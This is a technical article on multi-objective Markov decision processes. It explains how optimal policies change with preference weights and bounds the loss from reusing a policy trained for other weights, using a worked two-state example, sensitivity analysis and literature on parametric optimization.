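# How optimal policies change with preference weights in Markov decision processes, and the loss from reusing policies trained for nearby weights

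## The setting: weighted objectives and the loss from reusing a policy

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of choice over time under uncertainty. At every step, a decision-maker sees the current state, takes an action and receives a reward. The state and action determine how likely each next state is. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and solving an MDP means finding a policy that maximizes the expected total reward. Engineers use the model to control robots, lifts, power grids and water supplies. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns such a policy by trial and error.

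In many of these problems the reward combines several aims. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, whose operator wants to produce power, supply irrigation and avoid floods. Combining these aims into a single reward requires a weight for each. Changing the weights doesn't change how the reservoir behaves, but it may change which policy is best. Varying the weights therefore gives a family of MDPs with the same states, actions and dynamics but different weights. Someone with a policy computed for one set of weights will want to know how well it does under another, and how far the weights can move before a different policy becomes better.

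### How a policy comes to run at the wrong weights

Preference weights can change over time. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) describe a public transport operator who weighs commuters' time against pollution. Economists can estimate the monetary value of the lost hours, and the operator buys pollution credits on an open market, so the weight on pollution changes with the price of credits. Making a new plan every day may take too much computation for a complex network. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) describe a manufacturer in the same position, with a stable production line and volatile prices.

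In other cases the weights stay fixed, but someone has misjudged them. Hayes and colleagues describe the usual workflow, in which an engineer assigns bonuses and penalties, trains a policy, looks at the behaviour and adjusts the numbers. The engineer has to guess at the numbers because doubling the weight on power output does not generally double the power. They cite work on wet clutches, where one team built a single reward by hand and got acceptable results, and a later team found better policies by trying several ways of combining the objectives. *Robust Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Preferences* starts from the same difficulty, that an agent often has competing tasks and does not know exactly how to trade them off.

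Preferences also differ between users. *Transfer in Variable-Reward Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, by Mehta, Natarajan and colleagues, gives the example of drivers, who face the same physics but want different things from a journey.

Retraining would remove the loss in all these cases, but it takes computing time and experience and may mean taking a working system out of service. Even in the small grid game that Mehta and colleagues used as a test, the learning curves for a single weight vector run to about three million steps.

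### Definitions

The MDPs in the family share the same states, actions, transition probabilities, start-state distribution and discount factor γ < 1. Taking action a in state s gives a vector φ(s,a) of reward features, with one component for each objective, and φ_max is the largest norm among these vectors. A weight vector w turns the features into a scalar reward w·φ(s,a). A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t.

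The value vector of a policy π is its expected discounted sum of features:

ψ^π = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]

where φ_t is the feature vector at step t and the expectation also runs over the start state. Since the inner product is linear, the weights come out of the sum, and the value of π at weights w is

E[w·φ₀ + γ w·φ₁ + γ² w·φ₂ + …] = w·ψ^π.

After computing ψ^π once, we can evaluate the policy at every weight vector with a single inner product and no further simulation.

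The optimal value function V*(w) is the largest w·ψ^π over all policies. For any fixed w the problem is an ordinary MDP, so a classical theorem, restated by Roijers and colleagues, guarantees that some deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every start state. Such a policy always takes the same action in a given state. With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many of these policies, so V*(w) is a maximum over a finite list, though the list can be very long.

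Now let π′ be a policy that someone trained for weights w′, so that it is optimal there. The loss from using it at w is

V*(w) − w·ψ^π′.

Many papers call this quantity regret. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when π′ is still optimal at w. If several policies tie at w′, the loss can depend on which one training produced. Multiplying w by a positive constant multiplies the loss by the same constant without changing the optimal policies, so a loss figure means little without the scale of the weights. The definition also omits the cost of switching policies, which can be large. Hayes and colleagues mention military procurement, where a government that changes its plans pays to wind down one production line and start up the next.

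### A two-state example

A small example, solvable by hand, illustrates these quantities. The process alternates between states 1 and 2 regardless of the action taken. The discount factor is 0.9, and the process is equally likely to start in either state. The two objectives have weights x and 1−x. In state 1, action a gives the features (1,0) and action b gives (0,1). In state 2, action c gives (2,0) and action d gives (0,1). The largest feature norm φ_max is therefore 2, from action c.

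Suppose a policy gives feature vector r₁ in state 1 and r₂ in state 2. The discounted sum from state 1 is r₁ + 0.9r₂ + 0.81r₁ + … = (r₁ + 0.9r₂)/0.19, and from state 2 it is (r₂ + 0.9r₁)/0.19. Their average is 0.95(r₁ + r₂)/0.19 = 5(r₁ + r₂), so the value vector of each of the four deterministic policies is five times the sum of its two feature vectors.

| Policy | r₁ + r₂ | Value vector | Value at weight x |
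|---|---|---|---|
| (a,c) | (3,0) | (15,0) | 15x |
| (b,c) | (2,1) | (10,5) | 5 + 5x |
| (b,d) | (0,2) | (0,10) | 10 − 10x |
| (a,d) | (1,1) | (5,5) | 5 |

Suppose someone trains at x = 0.9. The best policy there is (a,c), worth 13.5. At x = 0.6 it is still the best of the four, so the loss is zero. At x = 0.45 it is worth 6.75 while (b,c) is worth 7.25, so the loss is 0.5. At x = 0.2 it is worth 3 while (b,d) is worth 8, so the loss is 5. The loss also depends on which of the two weights was used for training. If someone trains at x = 0.2 and reuses (b,d) at x = 0.9, the loss is 13.5 − 1 = 12.5, two and a half times the loss in the other direction.

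In this example, no action affects the next state, so the choices in states 1 and 2 are independent. In most MDPs, an action also changes which rewards can be reached later, which makes the value vectors harder to compute.

### Objectives and successor features

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning study this problem because a user's preferences over a vector of rewards may be unknown or unstable. The problem also arises in transfer learning, where researchers want experience on earlier tasks to help with a new task in the same environment. Barreto and colleagues wrote each task's reward as φ·w and defined the successor features ψ^π(s,a) as the expected discounted sum of φ after taking action a in state s and following π from then on. Averaging ψ^π(s,a) over start states gives the value vector ψ^π defined above.

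Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, showed that transfer with successor features and multi-objective reinforcement learning are the same problem. Any transfer problem with d features can be written as a multi-objective MDP with d objectives, in which the reward for objective i is the feature φ_i. A task then corresponds to a preference, and a policy's successor features are the same expectation as its multi-objective value, so any algorithm that learns one also learns the other. The equivalence also lets transfer use the convex coverage set, a concept from multi-objective work. This is a set of policies that contains an optimal one for every weight vector, and so for every new task whose reward is linear in the features.

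The two literatures differ over which weights they allow. Barreto and colleagues allow any real vector, and in one experiment they drew the rewards for objects in a maze from between −1 and 1. Alegre and colleagues, like most multi-objective work, use non-negative weights that sum to 1, reasoning that rescaling a reward does not change the optimal policy. Rescaling can make non-negative weights sum to 1, but it cannot remove negative weights. To handle those, one can list every feature twice, once with its sign reversed, so that a negative weight on φ_i becomes a positive weight on −φ_i. This doubles the dimension of the weight space, which matters for any method that has to search it.

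### Early work on vector rewards and stored policies

Douglas White's *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes* (1982) extended dynamic programming to vector rewards. Ordinary dynamic programming keeps one number for each state, the best value attainable from there. White's method keeps the set of Pareto-efficient vectors for each state. A vector is Pareto-efficient if no other attainable vector is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

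White's equations have a flaw that went unnoticed for about forty years. Mifrani (2023) demonstrated it in *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension* by building a process with two states, two actions and three successive decisions, and searching all 64 policies. Six return vectors were efficient, but White's equations produced thirteen, including (30.0, −7.8), which none of the 64 policies attains. The equations let the decision-maker follow a different continuation after each possible next state. A policy that depends only on the current state and the time cannot always do this, because two steps later it must take the same action in a given state whichever continuation led there. The equations become correct if policies may depend on the history of states, or if the dynamics are deterministic. The error cannot arise with a single objective, so it cannot arise once a weight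 vector is fixed.

There can also be too many efficient vectors to store. In *Multi-Objective Dynamic Programming with Limited Precision*, Mandow, Pérez de la Cruz and Pozas (2020) give a process with one state and two actions, worth (0,1) and (1,0), where policies that vary their action over time produce infinitely many efficient values. Under linear weights, two stored policies are enough for the same process, one that always takes the first action and one that always takes the second. Hayes and colleagues note that a finite convex coverage set always exists when states and actions are finite, which makes it sensible to build a library of stored policies.

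Natarajan and Tadepalli (2005), in *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, proposed such a library for preferences that vary over time. Their method stores a finite number of policies, picks a suitable one for each new weight vector and improves it by further learning. They hypothesized that a few optimal policies would perform well across the infinitely many weight vectors, and reported that this held in a version of the Buridan's ass problem and in network routing. Later work, such as *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), credits them with the "dynamic weights" setting.

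Mehta and colleagues made the storage rule explicit, for average reward per unit of time instead of a discounted sum. When new weights arrive, their learner computes the value of each stored policy at those weights, starts from the best one and continues learning. It keeps the new policy only if it beats the starting one by more than a set threshold. They tested this in a game in which a peasant gathers wood and gold and fights off enemies. A plain learner trained on one earlier weight vector learned more slowly at the test weights than a learner with no earlier training, because the old policy was a poor place to start. A second learner, which split the game into subtasks, seems to have avoided this problem, since skills such as walking to a given spot can be reused unchanged. Mehta, Natarajan and colleagues (2008) later developed the approach in a journal article under the same title. In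 all this early work, a stored policy is a starting point for more training. The loss defined above is a harsher measure, because it assumes that the old policy is used without further training.

### What linear weights cannot reach

A weighted sum sometimes correctly describes what people want. If the objectives are quantities of goods that someone buys and sells on an open market, utility is the sum of those quantities weighted by their prices. A weighted sum does not fit some other preferences, and a common example is a concern for fairness between several parties.

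The restriction can be seen by plotting the value vector of every available policy as a point in the plane. Maximising w·ψ^π means sliding a line perpendicular to w outwards, in the direction of w, until it reaches the last point. That point lies on the boundary of the convex hull of all the points. A Pareto-efficient policy can still lie inside the hull, in a dent between two corners, and then no choice of w makes it optimal.

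The two-state example has no dents, but adding a fifth policy worth (6,6) would create one. None of the other four policies is at least as good on both objectives. Yet no weight vector selects the fifth policy, because it is worth 6 at every x, while the better of (b,c) and (b,d) is always worth at least 6⅔. Someone who judges a policy by the lower of its two values would still choose the fifth, which scores 6, over the other four, which score 0, 5, 0 and 5.

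Choosing randomly between policies can improve on (6,6). If we choose once at the start, running (b,c) with probability 0.6 and (b,d) with probability 0.4, the expected value vector is (6,7), which is better on objective 2 and equal on objective 1. Hayes and colleagues report more generally that, with such mixtures, a convex coverage set suffices for any utility function of the expected values that increases in every objective. The mixture is good only on average, though. Each run follows either (b,c) or (b,d) to the end, and Hayes and colleagues remark that patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine. For a weighted sum, the expected utility of individual runs equals the utility of the expected values, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations.

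### The order of the tasks

Within the linear family, the first step is to map where the optimal policy changes, since a policy remains optimal as long as the weights stay inside its region. Outside that region, the policy's owner needs a bound on the loss, preferably one that does not require solving the new problem first. An owner of several policies can often do better than running just one of them by comparing their values in each state, a rule known as generalised policy improvement. How well any combination can do depends on which policies are in the library, so the next step is to choose the weights to train at. All of these steps take the new weights as given, but in practice the weights are estimates, so the last step is to allow for their error.

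## Mapping where the optimal policy changes

Changing the weights only sometimes changes the optimal policy. Where it changes depends on the geometry of the value vectors, so it helps to consider the value vectors of all policies together.

### The polytope of value vectors

For a policy π, let d(s,a) be the expected discounted number of times that π takes action a in state s. The value vector ψ^π is the sum of d(s,a)φ(s,a) over all states and actions. The numbers d(s,a) are nonnegative and satisfy one linear equation per state, which sets the discounted visits to that state equal to its start probability plus γ times the discounted flow into it. These constraints define a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides, whose corners come from deterministic policies. Since ψ^π is a linear function of d, the value vectors of all policies, including randomized ones, also form a polytope, and each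 of its corners is the value vector of a deterministic policy. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) use this argument in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*

In *Successor Feature Sets*, Brantley, Mehri and Gordon (2021) draw such a set for a three-by-three grid with two features. For one of the states, the set has five corners, and the policy at each corner is optimal for some reward. For example, the policy that always moves down is optimal when both weights are −1.

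In the two-state example, the four value vectors (0,10), (10,5), (15,0) and (5,5) are the corners of a parallelogram. Policy (a,d), at (5,5), is on the lower left. It is optimal only for negative weights, and never for x between 0 and 1. For example, at weights (−2,−3), where both objectives are to be minimized, it is worth −25 and the other three policies are worth −30 or −35.

V*(w) is the largest of finitely many linear functions w·ψ^π, so it is convex and piecewise linear. In the example it equals 10 − 10x up to x = 1/3, then 5 + 5x up to x = 1/2, then 15x. Each piece corresponds to one policy, and the weights it covers are that policy's optimality region. A breakpoint is a weight where two pieces meet and their policies have equal value.

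Convexity has a useful consequence. Suppose ψ is the value vector of an optimal policy at w, and ψ′ of an optimal policy at w′. Then w·ψ ≥ w·ψ′ and w′·ψ′ ≥ w′·ψ, and adding the two gives

(w − w′)·(ψ − ψ′) ≥ 0.

If we raise the weight on one objective and keep the others fixed, an optimal policy never collects less of that objective. This gives a quick check on trained policies. If two of them violate this inequality, at least one is not optimal for the weights it was trained on.

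### Continuous values, jumping policies

V*(w) is continuous but has kinks. The optimal policy stays the same within each region of weights and changes abruptly at the boundary. In the example, its value vector jumps from (0,10) to (10,5) as x passes 1/3, although both policies are worth 6⅔ at that point.

Berge's maximum theorem describes this behaviour in general, for the maximization of a function f(x,θ) over x in a set C(θ), where θ is a parameter. In the form given in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the theorem requires f to be continuous and C(θ) to be nonempty, compact and continuous in θ. The maximum is then continuous in θ, and the set of maximizers is nonempty, compact and upper hemicontinuous. The last property means that any open set containing all the maximizers at θ also contains all the maximizers at every nearby parameter. Here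 the parameter is w, and the same policies are available at every w, so the conditions hold.

With finitely many deterministic policies, the theorem means that any policy optimal at weights close enough to w is also optimal at w. A small change in the weights can still remove policies from the optimal set. At x = 1/3 both (b,d) and (b,c) are optimal, but at 0.33 only (b,d) is, and at 0.34 only (b,c) is. Whichever policy we select at 1/3, we have to switch to the other one on one side of it. The optimal set therefore lacks lower hemicontinuity at 1/3, which would require every policy optimal there to have optimal policies near it at all nearby weights.

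Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, applies Berge's theorem to changes in the whole reward function. The optimal action values change by at most 1/(1−γ) times the largest change in the reward, which is a factor of 10 in the two-state example. But if a state has finitely many actions and at least two are optimal, any rule that selects a deterministic optimal policy is discontinuous at that reward function. Xu proves this by adding a small ε to the action value of one tied action and using the Bellman equation, the recursive equation for optimal values, to find a reward that produces the new values. That reward differs from the original by at most (1+γ)ε, yet it makes that action the only optimal one. Randomizing evenly over the tied actions is also discontinuous, because the probabilities jump when one action becomes better than the others. Policies that randomize smoothly over all actions avoid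 the jump but lose some value.

Xu uses the result to explain abrupt changes of behaviour in language models trained by reinforcement learning, by reinterpreting published findings and running perturbation experiments. In the proof, the reward can change in any direction, but changing the weights can only rescale the given features. Two actions with identical successor features therefore stay tied at all weights, so this kind of tie does not cause abrupt changes when the weights change.

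### The region of a single policy

To find where a policy π is optimal, we do not need to compare it with every other policy. It is enough to consider changing its action once, in one state, and following π afterwards. If no such change improves the value in any state, π satisfies the Bellman equation and is optimal from every state. So π is optimal at w when

w·(ψ^π(s,π(s)) − ψ^π(s,a)) ≥ 0

for every state s and every alternative action a. Write g(s,a) for the vector in brackets. Each inequality confines w to one side of a plane through the origin, so the region is a convex cone. If π is optimal at two weight vectors, it is therefore optimal everywhere on the line between them.

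The calculation has four steps:

1. Solve the linear equations ψ^π(s) = φ(s,π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′|s,π(s)) ψ^π(s′), where the sum runs over next states s′.
2. For every state and action, compute ψ^π(s,a) = φ(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) ψ^π(s′).
3. Form the vectors g(s,a) and check that every w·g(s,a) is at least 0.
4. Divide each w·g(s,a) by the length of g(s,a), leaving out any g that is zero. The smallest result is the distance from w to the edge of the region.

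With n states and m actions in each, this takes n(m−1) inequalities, although there are m^n deterministic policies.

In the two-state example, the next state does not depend on the action, so g is the difference between the actions' immediate features. Choosing b over a in state 1 gives g = (−1,1), so the inequality is 1 − 2x ≥ 0. Choosing c over d in state 2 gives g = (2,−1), so the inequality is 3x − 1 ≥ 0. Choosing a over b or d over c reverses these signs.

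| Policy | State 1 requires | State 2 requires | Optimal for |
|---|---|---|---|
| (b,d) | x ≤ 1/2 | x ≤ 1/3 | x from 0 to 1/3 |
| (b,c) | x ≤ 1/2 | x ≥ 1/3 | x from 1/3 to 1/2 |
| (a,c) | x ≥ 1/2 | x ≥ 1/3 | x from 1/2 to 1 |
| (a,d) | x ≥ 1/2 | x ≤ 1/3 | no x |

This is why reusing (a,c), trained at x = 0.9, cost nothing at 0.6 and something at 0.45.

At x = 0.45 the best policy is (b,c), and the nearest breakpoint is 1/2. The weight vector is (0.45, 0.55), so w·g for the state 1 inequality is 0.1, and dividing by √2 gives a distance of 0.071. This matches the move to the breakpoint, since raising x by 0.05 changes both weights by 0.05. If the weights must sum to 1, step 4 needs a correction, because the shortest path to the plane may leave the set of allowed weights. The correction is to subtract the mean of g's components from each component before computing g's length. For g = (2,−1),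 this raises the distance from 0.157 to 0.165.

The procedure can also underestimate a region because its inequalities test whether π is optimal from every state, including states that π never reaches from the starting points. A poor action in one of those states violates an inequality without lowering π's value from the starting points. A violated inequality at a state with zero expected visits is a sign of this problem. Dropping the inequality isn't safe, because another action might lead into the unvisited state, and π's poor behaviour there would make that action look worse than it is. Improving π in the unvisited states before recomputing the region fixes the problem.

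### Sensitivity analysis on an inventory problem

Tan and Hartman (2011), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Reward Parameters*, derive the same kind of region from the Bellman equations, for rewards that depend linearly on uncertain parameters plus a known constant. They measure each parameter's error as a fraction ρ of its estimate. Every alternative action then gives an inequality c + b·ρ ≥ 0, where c is the current gap in action value and b is the rate at which the errors change that gap. With only one uncertain parameter, the nearest zero on each side gives the range over which the policy stays optimal. (As printed, their formula gives +∞ for an unlimited lower end and −∞ for an unlimited upper end. The signs should be swapped, as they are in the worked example.)

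That example is a shop that can hold three items and may owe a customer one. Demand each period is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. An item sells for $150, costs $20 to produce and costs $5 a period to store. The manager is unsure of two other figures, a fixed cost of about $40 for each order and a penalty of about $100 for a backlog. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is to restock to three items whenever fewer than two are left. This policy remains optimal if the ordering cost falls by up to 46% or rises by up to 4%. The backlog penalty can rise without limit but can fall by only 3%. Beyond either the 4% or the 3% limit, it becomes better to order nothing when one item is left.

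For errors in several parameters at once, Tan and Hartman compute a tolerance, the largest percentage by which all the parameters can be off, in any combination, with the policy still optimal. The tolerance is the smallest value, across the alternative actions, of c divided by the sum of the absolute values of the components of b. For the shop it is about 2%. The same calculation works for preference weights. In the two-state example at x = 0.45, the state 1 inequality has c = 0.1 and b = (−0.45, 0.55), so the tolerance is 10%. Raising 0.45 by 10% and lowering 0.55 by 10% makes both weights 0.495, and actions a and b tie.

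The tolerance shrinks if the errors can vary over time, falling to about 1% for the shop. Ordering nothing saves the fixed cost today but makes a backlog more likely, which forces an order later. Errors in the estimated ordering cost affect both today's saving and the later expense. These effects partly cancel if the estimate is off by the same percentage every time, but add up if the cost can be higher than estimated in one state and lower in another. Tan and Hartman prove that the tolerance for an action falls in this way exactly when switching to it increases some parameter's effect in one state and reduces it in another. A range calculated for constant weights is therefore too wide for someone whose weights change from day to day, like the transport operator buying pollution credits.

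Linear programming can also find these ranges. In the linear program for an MDP, the variables are the discounted visit counts d(s,a), the constraints are the flow equations, and the objective is the sum of d(s,a) w·φ(s,a). New weights change only the objective. If every state has a positive start probability, each corner of the feasible set corresponds to a deterministic policy, and the reduced costs are the action-value gaps w·g up to sign. A reduced cost measures the effect on the objective of bringing an unused variable into the solution. Parametric linear programming moves w along a line until one of these gaps reaches zero, swaps the corresponding action and continues. Tan and Hartman prefer the Bellman equations because they give the optimality conditions directly. The linear program is more useful when there are constraints, such as a limit on expected cost. *Sensitivity of constrained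 Markov decision processes* (Altman and Shwartz, 1991) uses a linear program to study how the optimal value and policy respond to changes in costs and transition probabilities.

### Finding every breakpoint for two objectives

With two objectives, a recursive search finds all the breakpoints, whereas testing a grid of weights could skip a narrow region. *Parametric Shortest Paths in a Linearly Interpolated Graph* (2026) gives such a method for shortest paths, and it carries over to MDPs if an MDP solver replaces the path-finding step. We solve the problem at both ends of the interval of weights, find where the two policies' value lines cross, and solve again at the crossing. If the solver finds a better policy there, we repeat the procedure on each side. Otherwise, the crossing is a breakpoint.

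In the two-state example, solving at the two ends of the weight range gives the policies (b,d) and (a,c). Their value lines, 10 − 10x and 15x, cross at x = 0.4, where both equal 6. Solving at x = 0.4 gives (b,c), which is worth 7 there. Its line crosses the other two at x = 1/3 and x = 1/2, and solving at those points gives no better policy. The search takes five solutions to find three regions, and in general it takes about two per region.

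The search can go wrong at an end of the interval where one objective has zero weight, because several policies may tie there, including some that do badly on that objective. The solver should break such ties in favour of the zero-weight objective. An inexact solver can also miss a region where another policy is optimal. If the end policies are exactly optimal at their own weights, and their shared value at the crossing weight is within ε of V*, then by convexity the better of the two loses at most ε at any weight in between.

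Tracking whole policies is safer here than tracking the action in one state, because an action can stop being optimal as x increases and later become optimal again, which a policy cannot do. Suppose one action leads to a later choice between (10,0) and (0,10), and another leads to (6,6). The first action is best for x below 0.4 and again for x above 0.6, with a different later choice in each range.

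### Moving between neighbouring policies

With three or more objectives, the weights no longer lie on a line, and a region can have many neighbours. Li and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1 and a positive start probability for every state. They show that, for almost all transition probabilities and rewards, two deterministic policies joined by an edge of the polytope choose different actions in exactly one state, which makes the search for neighbours manageable. The Pareto front, the set of Pareto-efficient value vectors, lies on the polytope's surface, so the result also applies to neighbours on the front.

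The proof starts from weights at which the two ends of an edge are the only optimal corners. Every policy that is optimal at those weights must mix the two end policies' actions, and the value vectors of these mixtures fill the edge, which is a straight segment. These vectors lie on a straight line if the end policies differ in one state, but trace a curve if they differ in more than one, except for a measure-zero set of transition probabilities and rewards. Outside that set, the end policies must therefore differ in only one state.

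The search follows from this result. It solves the MDP once, for any positive weight vector, and puts the resulting policy in a queue. For each policy in the queue, it

- evaluates all the policies that differ from it in one state,
- discards those that another one dominates,
- computes the convex hull of the remaining value vectors and the current one, and
- keeps the faces that meet at the current policy and belong to the Pareto front.

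The method adds new corners of those faces to the queue and stops when the queue is empty. A face belongs to the front if some non-negative combination of the normals of the facets meeting there has only positive components. With three objectives, an edge can be on the front even when neither of the facets that meet there is, so the method also checks lower-dimensional faces. Li and colleagues prove that the front's corners are connected, so the search reaches all of them.

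In the two-state example, the search starts from (b,c). Changing the action in one state gives (b,d) or (a,c), and neither dominates the other. The edges from (b,c) to these policies have normals (1,2) and (1,1), which give the breakpoints x = 1/3 and x = 1/2 when their components are rescaled to sum to 1. The only other policy one change away from either (b,d) or (a,c) is (a,d), which (b,c) dominates, so the search stops with three policies.

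Li and colleagues tested the method on MDPs with five or eight states, five to seven actions and three objectives. It recovered every face of the front. The running time of the benchmark, which builds a convex hull from all non-dominated deterministic policies, grew exponentially with the number of actions. A second test, with four objectives, compared the method with optimistic linear support, which solves the MDP again at each new weight vector it selects. The running time of optimistic linear support rose steeply with small increases in the number of states and actions, while that of Li and colleagues' method stayed manageable.

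These problems are very small, and their dynamics are fully known. With eight states and seven actions, each corner has 48 one-change policies to evaluate. With 10,000 states and the same seven actions, each corner would have 60,000, and solving the MDP again might take less computation than evaluating them all. Li and colleagues leave learned models, where evaluation errors could distort the front, to future work.

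The exceptions to "almost all" also matter, because people who design MDPs by hand often use round numbers and symmetry. If action c in the two-state example gave (1,0) instead of (2,0), both states would switch at x = 1/2, and the best policy would change from (b,d) to (a,c), with both actions changing at once. The policies in between, (b,c) and (a,d), would both have value (5,5), in the middle of the edge. A search that looks for faces meeting at a corner could get stuck there, since neither policy is a corner. Solving the MDP at a few random weights and comparing the values with those of the stored policies would reveal that the search had missed an optimal policy.

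A change of one action can still have a large effect. If π′ differs from π only in taking action a in state s, then

ψ^π′ = ψ^π + D(s)(ψ^π(s,a) − ψ^π(s,π(s))),

where D(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s under π′. In the example, switching from d to c changes the immediate features by (2,−1). State 2 has five discounted visits, so the value vector moves by (10,−5). In other problems the single action may decide the entire future. Imagine a fork where one branch pays (1,0) at every later step and the other pays (0,1). With a discount factor of 0.9, changing one action at the fork moves the value vector from (9,0) to (0,9). Counting the states in which two policies agree therefore says little about how similar their results are.

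### How many regions there can be

The number of regions is at most the number of deterministic policies, but it is usually far smaller. Research on shortest paths gives a better idea of the worst case. In the parametric version, each edge in a network has length aλ + b, and the question is how many times the shortest path changes as λ varies. This is a deterministic MDP with two objectives, in which the vertices are states and the edges are actions.

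*A Survey of Exact and Approximation Algorithms for Linear-Parametric Optimization Problems* (2025) credits Carstensen with the first proof that a network of n vertices can have n^Ω(log n) different cheapest routes, which is more than any polynomial in n. The matching upper bound, n^(log n + O(1)), is due to Gusfield. Nikolova conjectured that the number is at most polynomial for planar networks, which can be drawn without crossing edges, as most road maps roughly can. Gajjar and Radhakrishnan (2018), in *Parametric Shortest Paths in Planar Graphs*, disproved this by constructing planar networks with n^Ω(log n) cheapest routes. For costs that depend linearly on three parameters, they prove an upper bound of n^((log n)² + O(log n)) by counting the corners of a convex hull, as in the geometry above, but their method doesn't extend to four parameters.

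These cases can also occur with discounting. If the network is arranged in layers, multiplying the costs at step t by γ^−t cancels the discount.

In general linear programs, the optimal solution can change even more often. Murty showed that it can change exponentially many times as one parameter varies, as *Two-phase algorithms for the parametric shortest path problem* (2010) recounts. MDPs correspond to linear programs of a special form, so Murty's result doesn't prove that MDPs can have exponentially many regions. But the shortest-path result does show that some MDPs have more than polynomially many, so Natarajan and Tadepalli's hypothesis that a few stored policies are enough cannot hold for every MDP if each policy must be exactly optimal. These worst cases depend on carefully chosen costs. In series-parallel networks, for example, which are built by repeatedly joining smaller networks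 end to end or side by side, the number of lowest-cost routes grows only in proportion to n.

### Recognizing ties and near-ties

At a breakpoint, the best two actions in some state have the same value. In the two-state example, actions a and b in state 1 are both worth about 7.37 at x = 1/2, while b leads by 0.02 at x = 0.49. If each computed action value can be wrong by up to δ, a lead smaller than 2δ does not establish which action is better. An error of just over 0.01 in each value could therefore reverse the choice at x = 0.49.

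At x = 1/2, one training run may return (b,c) and another (a,c). Both score 7.5, so the scalar value doesn't show that their value vectors are (10,5) and (15,0), a difference that matters to someone who cares about objective 2. Other signs of a tie are an action that keeps changing between iterations while the value barely moves, or policies that differ between random seeds but have equal scores. A solver that always picks the first of several tied actions shows none of these signs, so it is worth recording the gaps between action values as well as the policy.

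The size of a gap w·g means little without the vector g. If g is zero, the actions are equivalent for every weight vector, and the tie can be ignored. If g is nonzero and w·g is zero, the weights are on the border where that action becomes as good as the policy's own. Otherwise, w·g divided by the length of g measures how close the border is. In Tan and Hartman's shop, ordering nothing with one item left is worth only $0.85 less than the best action, out of a total of $858.50. Because of this 0.1% gap, the ordering cost can rise by only 4% before the policy stops being optimal.

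## Bounding the loss of one reused policy

Once the weights leave the region where a stored policy is optimal, we can bound its loss because it was optimal at the weights it was trained for.

### The central inequality

Suppose someone trained a policy π′ for weights w′ and now uses it at w. Let ψ_w′ be its value vector, and let ψ_w be the value vector of a policy that is optimal at w. The loss is w·(ψ_w − ψ_w′). Writing w as (w − w′) + w′ splits it into two terms:

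loss = (w − w′)·(ψ_w − ψ_w′) + w′·(ψ_w − ψ_w′).

The second term compares the two policies at the old weights. Since π′ is optimal there, this term is zero or negative, and dropping it gives

V*(w) − w·ψ_w′ ≤ (w − w′)·(ψ_w − ψ_w′).

The right-hand side is a sum of two losses. Multiplying it out gives

(w·ψ_w − w·ψ_w′) + (w′·ψ_w′ − w′·ψ_w).

The first bracket is the loss we want to bound. The second is the loss from the opposite substitution, using the policy trained for w at the old weights w′, and the bound exceeds the first loss by exactly this amount.

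In the two-state example, suppose someone trains (b,d) at x = 0.2 and reuses it at x = 0.4. At x = 0.4, (b,d) is worth 6 and (b,c) is worth 7, so the loss is 1. The weights have changed by (0.2, −0.2) and the value vectors differ by (10, −5), so the bound is 2 + 1 = 3. The bound exceeds the loss by 2, which is the loss from using (b,c) at x = 0.2, where it gives 6 instead of 8.

### Weaker bounds that need less information

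Computing this first bound requires ψ_w, but with ψ_w we can compute the loss directly. The inequality is therefore mainly useful for deriving weaker bounds that need less information.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits an inner product to the product of the two vectors' lengths, gives

loss ≤ ‖w − w′‖ ‖ψ_w − ψ_w′‖.

Here an upper limit on the distance between the value vectors is enough. One such limit is always available. Each step contributes a feature vector of length at most φ_max, so a value vector is no longer than φ_max + γφ_max + … = φ_max/(1−γ), and two of them are at most twice that far apart. This gives

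loss ≤ 2φ_max‖w − w′‖/(1−γ),

which requires no knowledge of any policy.

Barreto and colleagues derive the same bound from the change in rewards. Let δ be the largest change in the reward of any state and action when the weights move from w′ to w. The optimal action values then change by at most δ/(1−γ), as in Xu's continuity result. The value of π′ also changes by at most this much, because the reward at each step changes by at most δ. The loss is at most the sum of these two limits, 2δ/(1−γ), for every starting state and first action. Since δ is at most φ_max‖w − w′‖, the previous bound follows.

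Another version of the bound uses how often the policies visit each state. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the central inequality to models that learn policies for many weight vectors in advance, then find weights that approximate a reward function supplied by the user. The paper bounds the loss by the total change in discounted visits multiplied by the largest error in the reward. The loss is therefore zero if the rewards match, and also if the two policies visit the same states equally often, however large the reward error.

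Tu and colleagues argue that fitting the weights by least squares accounts only for the reward error. They added a term that widens the gap between the fitted rewards of high-reward and low-reward states, and the average success rate on nine simulated navigation and manipulation tasks rose from 28.7% to 35.1%. This term is a proxy for the change in visits, which they cannot compute without the optimal policy, so the improvement is only indirect evidence for their explanation.

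For the move from x = 0.2 to x = 0.4, the bounds are as follows.

| Bound on the loss | What we must know | Value |
|---|---|---|
| (w − w′)·(ψ_w − ψ_w′) | both value vectors | 3 |
| ‖w − w′‖ ‖ψ_w − ψ_w′‖ | the distance between the value vectors, or a limit on it | 3.16 |
| change in visits × δ | both policies' discounted visits to each state and action, and δ | 4 |
| 2δ/(1−γ) | δ and γ | 8 |
| 2φ_max‖w − w′‖/(1−γ) | φ_max, γ and the weights | 11.3 |

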